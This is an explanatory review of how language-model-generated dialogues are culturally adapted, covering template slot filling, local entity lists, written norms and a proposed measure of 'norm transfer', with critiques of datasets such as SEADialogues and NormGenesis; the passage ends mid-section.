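# Cultural grounding of conversations written by language models: do local templates and entities carry local norms?

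## What does it mean for a generated conversation to be culturally grounded?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write many of the conversations that developers use to train and test other software. Cultural grounding means fitting those conversations to the people of a particular place or community. Developers commonly begin with a scenario template, a short description of a conversation with empty slots, such as "a guest arrives at a dinner in [CITY] where the host is serving [DISH]". They fill the slots with cultural entities, which are named things tied to a place or community, such as a dish, a festival, a personal name, a shop or a currency. Papers call this step slot filling or lexicalisation. A model then writes the dialogue from the filled template. This method puts local things into the conversation, but the speakers may not behave as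 local people would.

In an invented English conversation, Emily arrives at Mark's barbecue in Denver at twenty past seven, though he asked her to come at seven. She apologises twice and blames the traffic. Mark says he was starting to worry and has been keeping the burgers warm. A developer adapts the scene for Chile by changing Emily to Camila, Mark to Matías, Denver to Santiago and the burgers to choripanes (grilled sausages in bread). Nothing else changes, so Camila still apologises twice and Matías still says he was starting to worry.

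The two of them could instead follow a Chilean rule. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) quotes one from an existing etiquette dataset, which says that people may arrive slightly late to a social gathering but come on time to a formal or business meeting. Camila now walks in at twenty past seven, greets everyone and asks what she can carry outside. Matías has only just lit the charcoal and doesn't mention the time. When she leaves, he reminds her that a client expects them both at nine the next morning, and she promises to be in the lobby at ten to. The names and the sausages are the same as before, but the apology and the worry are gone, and the speakers now treat a party and a meeting differently.

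Surface adaptation changes only the names and objects in a conversation and keeps the source culture's situation, relationships and expectations. Deep adaptation changes those too. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of 127 publications, distinguishes between concepts, norms and values, and these distinctions are needed to tell the two kinds of adaptation apart. Concepts include most cultural entities, such as cuisines and holidays. Norms are rules or principles that govern how people behave. Values are beliefs about what is desirable, ranked by importance, that guide judgement across many situations.

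A conversation can get one of these right and another wrong. In the same etiquette dataset, a norm for Sudan is that guests come no more than ten minutes early or five to ten minutes late, out of respect for the host's preparations. A Chilean guest may hold the value of respect for a host just as firmly and still arrive twenty minutes late, so the value alone does not determine when a guest should arrive. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model's answers to direct questions about norms do not always match its behaviour in conversation, so a model could state the Chilean rule correctly and still write Camila's apology.

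In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 cultural benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Most of the prominent ones treat culture as facts to recall or attitudes to survey, whereas anthropologists study it as something people do with one another in particular settings. Dialogue is a natural place to look for culture in that sense.

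Which norms apply also depends on who is talking to whom. Cheng and colleagues separate norms that hold between people from norms that hold between a person and an AI system. Camila and Matías are characters, so the norms between people apply to them, including when to arrive at a barbecue. A chatbot can't break that norm itself, but it can make the separate mistakes of advising a user to ring the bell at seven sharp or addressing an elderly user too familiarly.

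### Why models write conversations, and what translation leaves behind

Recorded conversations are scarce and costly to collect in most languages, and private ones are hard to share. *DialogPII* (2026) avoids both problems by using synthetic transcripts to train software to detect personal information. A model translated the English dialogues into ten more languages and changed names, streets, institutions and healthcare systems to suit a chosen city. Annotators then corrected implausible details.

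Generated conversations are also needed for testing. In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), models played both the user and the chatbot in 38,400 dialogues across six languages. The prompt, or instructions, for the model playing the user included a persona, which is a short description of a speaker, such as their age, interests or temperament. A model judge, a model that scores another model's output against written criteria, sent back user lines that sounded unnatural or did not fit the persona.

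*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common ways of writing a persona. Some state a group outright ("a Hispanic woman"), while others give only a name ("Ms. Garcia"). A name can therefore be both a cultural entity and a persona.

Developers also use simulated users in place of customers to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as changing an order. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people and found that the simulated users asked more questions and were more polite. This is a problem when generated speakers need to follow local rules of politeness, because the model has its own default level of politeness. Language tutors can also use generated conversations, asking for the same exchange in simple or formal language. Developers may also use them for fine-tuning, the further training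 of an existing model on chosen examples, and errors in the conversations may then pass into the next model.

The older way to produce conversations in many languages was to translate English ones. *Multi3WOZ* (2023), a dataset of task-based dialogues, reports that most multilingual collections were made this way and that many were not adapted to the target culture. *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (Vasselli, Kardinata et al., 2025) finds that the translated dialogues keep American or British settings, brands and names, so the data stays culturally English. *SEADialogues* (Al Kautsar, Candra et al., 2025), a Southeast Asian dataset, notes that translated dialogues often flow unnaturally even when they contain local entities.

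Vasselli and colleagues propose an alternative in which a model reduces each line to its function and its details, swaps the details, and then writes a new line in the target language. In Italian, for example, a restaurant's boast about its Cuervo Gold margaritas becomes a boast about its Negroni. Human raters scored the Italian, German and Chinese dialogues above both machine and professional translations for cultural relevance, coherence and fit to the situation, so swapping details well has some value. But the method deliberately preserves the function of each line. If local manners call for a guest to refuse an offer before accepting it, an English guest's immediate "yes, please" still becomes an immediate acceptance, unless the model departs from the function it was given.

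A conversation can lack local manners even when it mentions few objects that could be swapped for local ones. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) had a model translate an email request from English into Japanese under three prompts. Readers found the message significantly more appropriate when the model was told who the audience was than when it was only told to translate, and detailed guidance on Japanese communication added a smaller gain. Only the detailed guidance significantly raised readers' willingness to do what the email asked.

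### Country as a stand-in for culture

Judging whether a conversation follows "the local norm" requires deciding what counts as local, and researchers usually choose a country. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. Of these papers, 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language, and 17 used both together. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) found that 36% of 57 papers used nationality as the proxy, and that 28% listed as a limitation that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

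The practice has continued despite the criticism. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CultureMINE*, reviewed over 375 papers, more than half of them from 2025, and found that datasets still rely more on coarse substitutes for culture than on social science frameworks. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, also treat countries as proxies for cultures, though they study measurement units, which countries do standardise.

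Norms are harder to assign to a single country. Customs can differ by region, as with tofu pudding, an example from Liu and colleagues, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. Norms also vary with ethnicity, religion, class and generation, which cut across borders. Adilazuarda and colleagues point out that each person belongs to several cultures at once and draws on them as the situation demands. A guest at a Santiago barbecue, for example, is also somebody's colleague and perhaps a member of a church.

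An average for a whole country can hide large differences within it. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries carry out retail tasks with an AI agent built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the widest gap in success rates was between two groups of Americans. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. In the 18–34 group, the only one the study recruited in every country, the rates for the two American groups were 49.2% and 41.0%, and India (46.2%), Nigeria (43.7%) and Kenya (43.5%) fell between them. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. The groups were small, about 40 people each, and completing a return does not test etiquette.

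Researchers keep using countries to stand for cultures because norm collections carry country labels and because developers release products by country. Cheng and colleagues call the country a practical proxy and allow for larger or smaller units. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) sensibly recommends treating such proxies as partial views of a culture. Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that "localisation" is a better name than "cultural competence" for the goal of much of this work, because it ties a system to identifiable users and doesn't imply that the system understands a whole culture. A generated conversation that scores as wrong for Chile may therefore be right for a particular family or generation there.

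### A definition of norm transfer

Norm transfer is a rise in norm-following behaviour that comes from local entities or templates when nobody has stated the norm. To measure it for entities, take a culture *c*, one of its norms, and a scenario template in which the norm could apply. Then:

norm transfer = P(output follows the norm | template with *c*'s entities) − P(output follows the norm | same template with neutral entities)

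A researcher estimates each probability P by generating many conversations and counting. A value of zero means the entities made no difference, and a negative value means they made the behaviour less local.

A test of whether local details carry local norms has to leave the norm out of the prompt. If the prompt includes the norm that Chilean guests may come late, a host who is relaxed about lateness shows only that the model can follow an instruction, not that the mention of choripanes led it to apply the norm.

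Even when the input is neutral, meaning it has no cultural cue (anything that hints at a culture, from a shop name to "I am from France"), a model writes speakers whose behavior fits some culture. That culture is the model's cultural default. If the default already agrees with the norm, the neutral score is high and leaves little room for a rise, so a small rise may reflect the choice of norm more than any weakness of the entities. The informative norms are those on which culture *c* differs from the default.

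Whatever fills a template's slots will change the output somewhat, because models react to almost any change in a prompt. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with a placebo-style control. They gave four models a detail about an imagined person, then asked multiple-choice questions. Some details were cultural (a country, a personal name, a food or a kinship term), while others had little or no cultural content, such as a favourite programming language, a favourite planet or a house number. Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed their answers as much for the irrelevant details as for the cultural ones. Only GPT-4 changed its answers more for the cultural details.

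All four models are long superseded, and current ones may well resemble GPT-4 in this respect or improve on it. But *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports a similar complication for GPT-4o and Claude, whose ratings sometimes changed more in response to irrelevant details than to demographic ones, though in no consistent pattern. A norm-transfer experiment therefore needs a condition with irrelevant cues, and only the increase beyond what that condition produces is good evidence that the local content of the entities mattered.

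The figure also applies only to the entities used to produce it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) shows that different signals of the same group lead to different average behaviour, so a result for Chilean first names can't be assumed to hold for Chilean food.

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher uses the barbecue template, in which a guest arrives twenty minutes late, to generate 200 conversations in each of four conditions. A conversation follows the Chilean norm if neither speaker treats the lateness as a fault.

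| Condition (invented data) | Follow the norm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral entities | 60 of 200 | 0.30 |
| Neutral entities plus a house number and a favourite planet | 74 of 200 | 0.37 |
| Chilean names, food and city | 84 of 200 | 0.42 |
| Neutral entities, with the norm stated in the prompt | 180 of 200 | 0.90 |

Norm transfer is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.21, which excludes zero. But a house number and a planet alone account for a rise of 0.07. The remaining 0.05 has an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.15, which is compatible with no effect. With 2,000 conversations in each condition and the same shares, the interval would shrink to about 0.02 to 0.08, and the researcher could claim a small effect of the Chilean content. These intervals treat the conversations as independent, but conversations that share a template provide less information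 than their number suggests, so a real experiment would need many templates. The 0.90 in the last row shows that the model can write a relaxed host, so inability to do so doesn't explain the low scores.

The researcher should also run a template about a business meeting, where the same Chilean norm calls for punctuality. If the model also makes Camila late for her client, it has produced a stereotype of Chileans, but it would still score as following the norm if the researcher counted only unapologetic lateness.

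## How do scenario templates and lists of local entities produce a conversation?

Developers were filling templates with local entities before language models could write whole dialogues. They needed data for task-oriented dialogue systems, which exchange messages with a customer to book a table or find a train. They often started with MultiWOZ, a collection of English dialogues about hotels, restaurants and trains in and around Cambridge, England. A system trained on those dialogues is of little use for finding a hotel in Jakarta.

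### Moving Cambridge to other cities

*GlobalWoZ* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2021) moved the MultiWOZ dialogues to new cities in four steps. A program replaced each English entity with a labelled placeholder, so the name of a Cambridge attraction became [attraction-name0]. Google Translate put the resulting templates into Chinese, Spanish and Indonesian, and translators corrected 500 test dialogues in each language. The researchers then collected lists of real hotels, restaurants and sights in Shanghai, Barcelona and Jakarta from travel websites. Finally, a program filled the placeholders with entities drawn at random from those lists. The team could extend the method to 20 languages by skipping the human corrections.

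Training with local entities made systems much more accurate on dialogues about real local places. Ding and colleagues measured how often a system correctly recorded everything the user had asked for, such as the area, price and day. Systems trained with translated English names did this in 3.65% of cases, and systems trained with local names in 28.96%. A further comparison, which included English, tested the effects of the names and the surrounding sentences separately. Accuracy averaged 3.20% when only the sentences were in the right language, 3.05% when only the names were local, and 38.13% with both. These scores measure comprehension and don't show whether the dialogues follow local norms, since a system can record that a customer wants a cheap room on Friday whether or not the clerk greets the customer properly.

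The relocated customer in Jakarta still asks what a customer in Cambridge asked, in the same order. Random filling also caused a new fault, because a customer could ask for an expensive restaurant and get a cheap one. *Multi3WOZ*, which moves the dialogues to Dubai, Paris and Ankara, avoids this by pairing each English entity *e* with one local entity *e′*. It allows a pair only if

*v*(*e*, *s*) = *v*(*e′*, *s*) for every categorical slot *s*

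where *v*(*e*, *s*) is the value that entity *e* has for slot *s*, and a categorical slot is one with a fixed set of answers, such as cheap, moderate and expensive. A cheap restaurant in Cambridge therefore becomes a cheap restaurant in Ankara, and the rest of the dialogue still makes sense.

Native speakers also advised on the slots. The Arabic version drops postcodes, which matter little in Dubai. Out of respect for local culture and religion, the team replaced "gastropub" with "Arab" as a type of restaurant, and nightclubs with water parks. Dubai has nightclubs, so replacing them reflects a judgement about what is proper to discuss, and is the closest that either dataset comes to putting a norm into an entity list.

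*Multi3WOZ* gave outlines to 320 native speakers of Arabic, French and Turkish, who wrote the dialogue. An outline might specify that the customer wants a restaurant and that the booking is for 18:45, and the writer would compose the line. The work took 14 months and cost about $64,500 for 27,480 dialogues, or roughly $2.35 each. On an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, a sample of the Arabic lines scored 0.54 against their English originals, while corrected machine translations of the same dialogues scored 0.91. The writers evidently used their freedom over wording, and could choose how a clerk should address a customer, but they couldn't change who asks for what, or when, because the dialogues follow the same sequence in all four languages.

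Any local manners in these dialogues therefore came from the people who wrote them. In newer pipelines, a language model writes the lines.

### From template to prompt in SEADialogues

Al Kautsar and colleagues used this method to produce SEADialogues, a set of 32,000 dialogues covering six Southeast Asian countries. The dialogues are in Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau, which are all languages of Indonesia, and in Thai, Malay, Vietnamese, Tamil and Tagalog.

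The team began with 100 topics, such as favourite childhood television shows, and wrote 300 scenario templates and 210 persona templates for them. The templates have slots for things like a language, a city, a food or a type of song. *CultureConverse* (2026) also starts from culture-neutral templates, but uses a model to write them.

The pipeline fills the slots from a list of entities that people compiled by hand. Each entity is tagged with one or more languages or as general. Under television shows, for example, *wayang* (puppet theatre) has Indonesian and Javanese tags, *cải lương* (a form of southern Vietnamese opera) has a Vietnamese one, and plain "drama" is general. The pipeline matches entities to the language of the conversation by these tags, using language as a proxy for culture.

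Some combinations of local entities make no sense, such as Jakarta in Thailand. To prevent them, Al Kautsar and colleagues wrote a dictionary of permitted pairs. If a template has slots for a film and its genre, and the film is the Indonesian thriller *The Raid*, the genre can be action or martial arts but not romance. The dictionary also links cities with countries and ceremonies with foods.

Each conversation covers two scenarios, chosen with the help of software that groups scenarios by meaning. The paper describes taking both from the same group so that the change of subject is smooth, but the instructions on the project's code page recommend taking them from different groups so that the change is clear.

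The example below shows how the parts fit together. The combination is invented, but the parts come from the published samples, with the wording shortened.

| Part of the prompt | Template | After slot filling |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario | A loved a popular [LANGUAGE] [TV_SHOWS-1]; B grew up with a [LANGUAGE] [TV_SHOWS-2] | A loved a popular Javanese puppet show; B grew up with a Javanese historical drama |
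| Second scenario | Two people recall their first action film in a small-town [LANGUAGE] cinema | Two people recall their first action film in a small-town Javanese cinema |
| Persona A | A [trait] [gender] who loved animated [MOVIE_TYPE] films | Agus Nugraha, a witty man who loved animated adventure films |
| Persona B | A [trait] [gender] who values [MOVIE_TYPE] television | Kartika Indriani, a patient woman who values historical drama on television |

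The final prompt is an instruction to write a conversation between Agus and Kartika, only in Javanese, that starts with the first scenario and moves smoothly to the second. It also sets the number of turns (the dialogues average about 14) and requires the model to mark where the subject changes.

Apart from the language, the only Javanese material in this prompt is two names, a puppet show and the word "Javanese". The list tags historical drama as Javanese, but the genre exists almost everywhere. The names follow an imported pattern, because the pipeline gives everyone a first and a last name, while many Javanese people have only one name.

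Filling the slots before writing the lines avoids a grammatical problem. Ding and colleagues inserted names into finished sentences, but in many languages a name affects the words around it. In French, for example, a traveller goes *à Lyon* but *au Havre*. *CLSE*, a collection of entities in 34 languages for testing such cases, warns that native speakers may find these errors silly, jarring or even offensive. A model that already has the name can write the sentence to fit it.

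GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse 8B each wrote 1,000 dialogues per language. Quality varied widely, and Llama 3.1's Javanese scored near the bottom of the scale for naturalness. All four models date from 2024 and are long superseded. The project's code page still cites the 2025 paper and offers the same 32,000 dialogues, so there is no sign of a version written by newer models.

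### One instruction about manners for eight languages

The prompt's one request about how the speakers should behave is that they converse "in a polite setting" and use honorifics, meaning titles and other respectful forms of address. The wording is the same for all eight languages and every pair of speakers.

The code page says the dataset is built on curated knowledge that includes "communication norms". The seven data files it lists contain themes, scenario templates, entities, personas, personality traits, names and permitted pairs, but no list of norms.

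A general request for honorifics leaves the choice of form mostly to the model. Javanese speakers choose among speech levels according to age, rank and closeness. The prompt in the example gives Agus's and Kartika's tastes and temperaments, but not their ages or how they know each other. They could be cousins, or a head teacher and a new member of staff. The model has to invent a relationship before it can choose a form of address. If it makes them old school friends, the instruction to be polite may lead it to use a form that real friends would find stiff.

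The templates can also carry values of their own. In one published scenario, two people discuss how strong female leads in [LANGUAGE] action films inspired them to be more assertive. Filling the slot changes the language of the films, but the speakers treat becoming more assertive as a good thing in every version.

Every prompt includes an instruction to use honorifics, so their presence in the output can't count as norm transfer. Al Kautsar and colleagues also generated no comparison set without local entities. They didn't need one for their aim of building a dataset, but without one we can't tell what effect the puppet shows and festivals had on the speakers' behaviour.

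The missing comparison would be easy to run because the entity list already includes general entries such as "drama" and "mystery thriller". A researcher could generate the Javanese dialogues once with Javanese entries, and once with general entries and general wording in place of the language slot. Repeating both runs without the sentences about politeness and honorifics would give four conditions. The Javanese language would still be a strong cultural cue in all four, so the experiment would measure what the entities add to the language. A developer needs to know this to decide whether to compile a list.

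*Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this design. It compares real consultations from India and the United States with synthetic ones generated with and without a clinical note about the patient. The note tied the doctor's questions more closely to the case, but it reduced everyday language and switching between languages. Synthetic Indian consultations often drifted towards American patterns of interaction. A clinical note differs from a list of foods and festivals, but the result suggests that extra detail can make a conversation more specific and its speech less local.

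### Errors in the entity lists

Lists compiled by hand can still contain errors. The dictionary of ceremonies and foods printed in the SEADialogues paper lists *bánh chưng* as a ceremony, with phở or bánh mì as its food. But bánh chưng is a cake of sticky rice, mung beans and pork that Vietnamese families eat at Tết, the lunar new year. Tết has its own entry, which permits phở, bánh mì and fresh spring rolls but omits bánh chưng, the dish most closely tied to the festival.

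Another entry, *Kaharian ng Bagong Taon*, is tagged as Malay but is Tagalog for roughly "Kingdom of the New Year". The only food allowed for it is nasi lemak, the coconut rice that Malaysians commonly eat for breakfast. Nasi lemak is also the only food allowed for Chinese New Year in Malay conversations.

With lists this short, a single error can affect many conversations. Only two of the ceremonies have a Vietnamese tag, Tết and *bánh chưng*, and *bánh chưng* is a cake. If the program draws evenly between them, half of the Vietnamese conversations that need a ceremony from this dictionary will use the cake as the ceremony. If it also draws on the two entries for general use, Eid and Ramadan markets, the share is a quarter.

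The dictionary alone doesn't show how many finished dialogues contain the mistake. A capable model might write about Tết instead, using its own knowledge to correct the list that was supposed to guide it. The human ratings could not have exposed either error, because native speakers rated only the Indonesian, Javanese, Minangkabau and Thai dialogues.

Other entries are correct but uninformative. For Loy Krathong, the Thai festival at which people float small decorated baskets on water, the permitted foods are pad thai, green curry and mango with sticky rice. Thai people also eat these at other times, so a conversation can pair the festival with green curry and include nothing particular to the day. The Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau entries for Hari Raya, the feast at the end of Ramadan, are more informative because they include *ketupat*, rice cakes in woven palm leaves that families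 make for the occasion. The Malay entry allows only nasi lemak, satay and laksa. A rule that only excludes impossible pairs does not distinguish foods made for a festival from foods eaten at any time.

The published pairs also link things only with other things. The same kind of file could link Hari Raya with asking one's elders for forgiveness, a custom of the day in Indonesia and Malaysia. It would then give the speakers a custom to follow as well as food to eat.

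### Ways to build an entity list

Developers can get a list of local entities from a database, a model, or people who live in the culture. Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues used all three sources to build SCALE, a collection of cultural entities from 29 countries (*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, 2026).

They wanted lists from outside the model because the models they tested mentioned the United States far more often than Indonesia. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o general questions about topics such as dishes, festivals and landmarks, without naming a country. Gemini's answers mentioned something from the United States 63% of the time and something from Indonesia 6% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 53% and 7%.

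The database was Wikidata, the open store of facts behind Wikipedia. A program followed links such as "instance of" from a category like "traditional costume" to the items in it. This takes little work and can be done for any country, but it reproduces Wikidata's gaps, which are widest for many non-Western countries. Coverage also varies by subject. Landmarks and historical events make up about 90% of Stepanyan and colleagues' data. Clothing and food are scarce, though people are more likely to mention them at a dinner or a wedding.

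To fill the gaps, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the items they already had for a country and category and asked for 30 more. They did this ten times, adding each batch to the list of items to avoid, and got up to 300 candidates for each combination. Models can invent dishes that sound real, so the researchers ranked the candidates by popularity in web searches. Three local annotators checked the least popular 30%, and the researchers included the other 70% unchecked.

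That check targets obscure inventions, but *bánh chưng* is a real and famous cake. Even in the wrong category, it would probably rank among the popular items that nobody checks. The annotators judge whether an item belongs to a given category in their country, so they would have caught the mistake if they had been asked about this one.

Stepanyan and colleagues kept an item in the collection if at least one of the three annotators approved it. They chose this lenient rule to keep regional items that many people in the country don't know, but it also lets in more false items. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each annotator, judging independently, wrongly approves a false item one time in ten. The item then gets in with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, compared with about 0.03 if two of the three had to approve it. Suppose also that only three in ten annotators would recognise a genuine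 village dish. The dish gets in with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 under the lenient rule and about 0.22 under the stricter one. The extra errors are reasonable to accept in a collection meant for auditing models. For slot filling, the stricter rule looks safer because one false entry can turn up in hundreds of dialogues.

Asking local people was the most expensive method, so the researchers limited it to food, clothing and festivals in nine countries. It produced about 200 items per subject that the other methods had missed. *Crowdsource, Crawl, or Generate?* (2025) compared similar options for Southeast Asian images. Images that a program collected from the web were culturally relevant about 85% of the time and cost less than contributions from local people, while AI-generated images failed to reflect the region accurately. The result for AI-generated images may not apply to lists, because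 image generators have improved since then and a picture of a dish is harder to get right than its name.

A developer can also skip the list and let the model choose substitutes as it adapts each dialogue. Vasselli and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o models on 92 English dialogues that native speakers had already adapted into Arabic, Indonesian, Russian and Swahili. When the model changed a detail, the human adapters had usually changed it too (a precision of 0.89). But the model made only about 77% of the changes the humans made, and 70% in Swahili, so some details from the English originals remained.

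Its choices were also better for some kinds of entity than others. An Indonesian speaker on the research team judged all 66 city names and all 20 given names correct, but only 90 of the 129 songs, albums, films, musicians, actors and directors, or about 70%. Current models probably do better, but the pattern still suggests that hand-made lists are more useful for music and film than for the names of cities and people.

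*DialogPII* relies even more on the model. Its prompt for replacing the names in an English dialogue calls for a mix of typical local names and names from immigrant backgrounds, which a list of typical names for one language would leave out. It also instructs the model to replace any activities, settings or habits that would be unusual in the target city, and the model has to judge which ones are unusual because no list defines them.

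## What can be given to the model besides local names and things?

Besides lists of entities, developers can give the model norms written into the prompt, corrected examples, facts looked up about the culture, or a script of what each line of the conversation does. Some of these inputs state the local behaviour, and others leave the model to infer it.

### Written norms

The most direct input is the norm itself. *NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) started from 50 norms of Chinese conversation from the Linguistic Data Consortium, a US archive of language data, with five norms for each of ten kinds of exchange, such as apologising, making a request or answering a compliment. ChatGPT wrote further Chinese norms on the same pattern, then corresponding American norms. Native speakers who had lived in the culture for at least ten years corrected or discarded these, leaving 133 Chinese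 norms and 134 American ones.

One of the Chinese norms covers a compliment from someone of higher status. The junior person can reply that they still have many shortcomings and will keep learning from their seniors. In the American counterpart, the junior person says thank you and accepts the compliment gracefully.

For each norm, ChatGPT then listed ten short scenes in which the norm would come up, each consisting of a relationship and a place, and expanded each scene into a fuller situation. It used the norm and the situation to write a dialogue in which a speaker either follows or breaks the norm. Finally, it labelled every turn as following the norm, violating it or not relevant to it. This produced 4,231 dialogues of about seven turns each. The scenes made the wording more varied than when ChatGPT worked from the norm alone. They also specify who is talking to whom, which the SEADialogues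 prompts don't.

Human raters judged 92.5% of the Chinese dialogues they read and 86.5% of the English ones faithful to the prompt, meaning that the main topic of the dialogue matched the norm. This criterion points to a limit of the method. A conversation that starts from a norm tends to be about that norm, but a norm that people take for granted may leave little trace in what they say. At a barbecue in Santiago, for example, nobody need mention the time when a guest arrives at twenty past seven.

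A dialogue could also follow the correct norm without sounding local. Raters gave the model's Chinese dialogues 3.78 out of 5 for sounding like the work of a native speaker, compared with 4.60 for 20 dialogues that native speakers wrote for the same task. The English scores were 4.78 and 4.95. Models write much better Chinese now than in 2023, but a developer still has to check the norm and the wording separately.

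ChatGPT's labels for which turns violate a norm are less reliable than the dialogues themselves. Annotators corrected the labels in 200 dialogues per language and found that only 53.6% of the Chinese turns and 51.2% of the English turns marked as violations were violations. ChatGPT's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both false alarms and misses, was 0.66 for Chinese and 0.68 for English. Many of the false alarms were turns that only led up to the offence. A model trained on such labels could learn to treat harmless lines as rude.

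### Finding the norms that apply

Li and colleagues started from a norm and had ChatGPT invent a scene for it. A developer who starts from a scenario must instead find the norms that apply. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to do this. That model reads a user's question and writes down the relevant norms. A second model, which the researchers left unchanged, answers the question with those norms in its prompt. In the paper's example, the answer to a request for sunscreen advice also covers suitable clothing.

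On 483 questions with known reference norms, the method raised the share of answers with at least one point that matched the reference from 52.4% to 76.8%. Looking up norms in the training data and adding them directly gave 50.9% or 49.1%, depending on the search method, no better than adding nothing.

The special training accounts for little of this gain. Most of it seems to come from asking for the norm as a separate step. Qwen3.5-4B, the small model that answered the questions, reached 75.4% when a copy without that training wrote the norms first. Two human annotators checked the answers to 50 of the questions. Their scores averaged 51% without norms, 73% with norms from the trained model and 75% with norms from an untrained one that had seen three examples.

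These answers are advice, so an answer can succeed by mentioning the norm, whereas a character in a dialogue has to act on it, usually without mentioning it. The method also passes on mistakes. If the first model writes a norm that is wrong or too broad, the second model's prompt doesn't indicate how far to trust it. The prompt also doesn't indicate which norm to follow when two conflict. Zhang and colleagues warn that written norms can turn a common practice into an obligation.

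Norms can also come from existing conversations. Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, collected about 23,000 Chinese conversations, mostly from television. Language models described the norms in each conversation and any violations, producing about 110,000 descriptions. Annotators who knew the culture then grouped the norm descriptions under 35 general headings, which cover 64% of them.

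Each heading records a rule and details of how it applies. For "Respect for Authority", these details are the settings where it applies (workplaces, families and organisations), who owes respect to whom, and a sketch of a violation. The same fields would be useful in a scenario template because they specify when a norm applies and to whom.

The descriptions need checking. Annotators found 81% of a sample relevant to the conversation before several models filtered the descriptions, and 88.4% afterwards. Judgements about whether a speaker had violated the norm were right only 60.3% of the time before filtering and 66.1% afterwards. Television drama depends on conflict, so it probably contains more open violations than ordinary life.

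Even so, the material helped models interpret the conversations. In one set of television dialogues, Llama 3.1 8B's score for recognising emotions rose from 24.7 to 29.8 out of 100. Pujari and Goldwasser added the setting and the speakers' relationships along with the norms, so the norms may not account for the whole gain.

### Worked examples and the repair of mistakes

A rule about apologising doesn't determine how a Korean student should phrase an apology to a friend. Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, used worked examples to improve the wording. They prepared 120 norms each for American English, Chinese and Korean. GPT-4.1 turned each norm into short scenarios, then expanded each scenario into a three-to-five-sentence situation describing the speakers' roles, feelings and level of formality.

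The system uses the examples before GPT-4.1 writes any dialogue. It searches a small set of situations that people have corrected and picks those that match the new one in intention, emotional tone and pattern of exchange. GPT-4.1 revises the new situation with these as a guide, scores the result and decides whether to revise again. After an average of 1.2 rounds, it writes a dialogue of 5 to 15 turns.

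Two Korean dialogues illustrate the faults that Hong and colleagues wanted to remove. In the first, which represents earlier methods, the level of politeness changes abruptly, and one friend consoles another by suggesting that they be more careful next time, which sounds like a lecture. In the NormGenesis version, Jihoon admits he worried that he had spoiled the mood. Seoyeon taps him on the shoulder and says she has had plenty of awkward moments too.

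The examples improved the language more than the fit to the norm. Scores for language rose from 3.59 to 4.91 out of 5 in Korean and from 3.60 to 4.93 in Chinese. The situations already matched the norm, which had been in the prompt from the beginning, so scores for fit started at 4.58 and 4.86 and had little room to rise. The scores may somewhat overstate the gains, because the same scoring procedure helped decide when to stop revising.

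NormGenesis also contains 3,600 conversations in which a speaker breaks a norm and then repairs the damage. The repairs differ by language.

| Repair | American English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 98.7% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Explanation | 91.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Empathy | 90.6% | 62.0% | 89.2% |
| Compensation | 82.8% | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Most common order | Explanation, apology, compensation (33%) | Apology, explanation, compensation (29%) | Empathy, apology, explanation (32%) |

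Hong and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that the method captures real cultural differences. But the figures describe conversations GPT-4.1 wrote, and without comparing them with recorded apologies, we can't tell whether Koreans really begin with empathy. The order could equally come from the hand-corrected examples or from associations the model learned about how Koreans talk. In each language, even the most common order appears in at most a third of the conversations.

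### Retrieved cultural knowledge

Correcting norms and examples by hand requires people who know the culture, which limits how many cultures a project can cover. Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, built a much larger collection by asking GPT-3.5 for short statements about customs and beliefs. After merging duplicates, they had 167,000 statements about some 11,000 cultural groups, at a cost of about $112 in fees.

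Their dialogues start from a short story about two people from different cultures. A program finds the two statements closest in meaning to the story and adds them to the prompt. It first replaces the characters' names with X and Y, because names can skew the search. In one story, John, an American, is paying for dinner in Tokyo and wants to leave 10,000 yen for a bill of 8,000. Without any added statements, GPT-3.5 has his friend Kenji thank him for the generous tip. When the prompt includes a statement that tipping is uncommon in Japan and can seem rude, Kenji tells him that 8,000 is enough.

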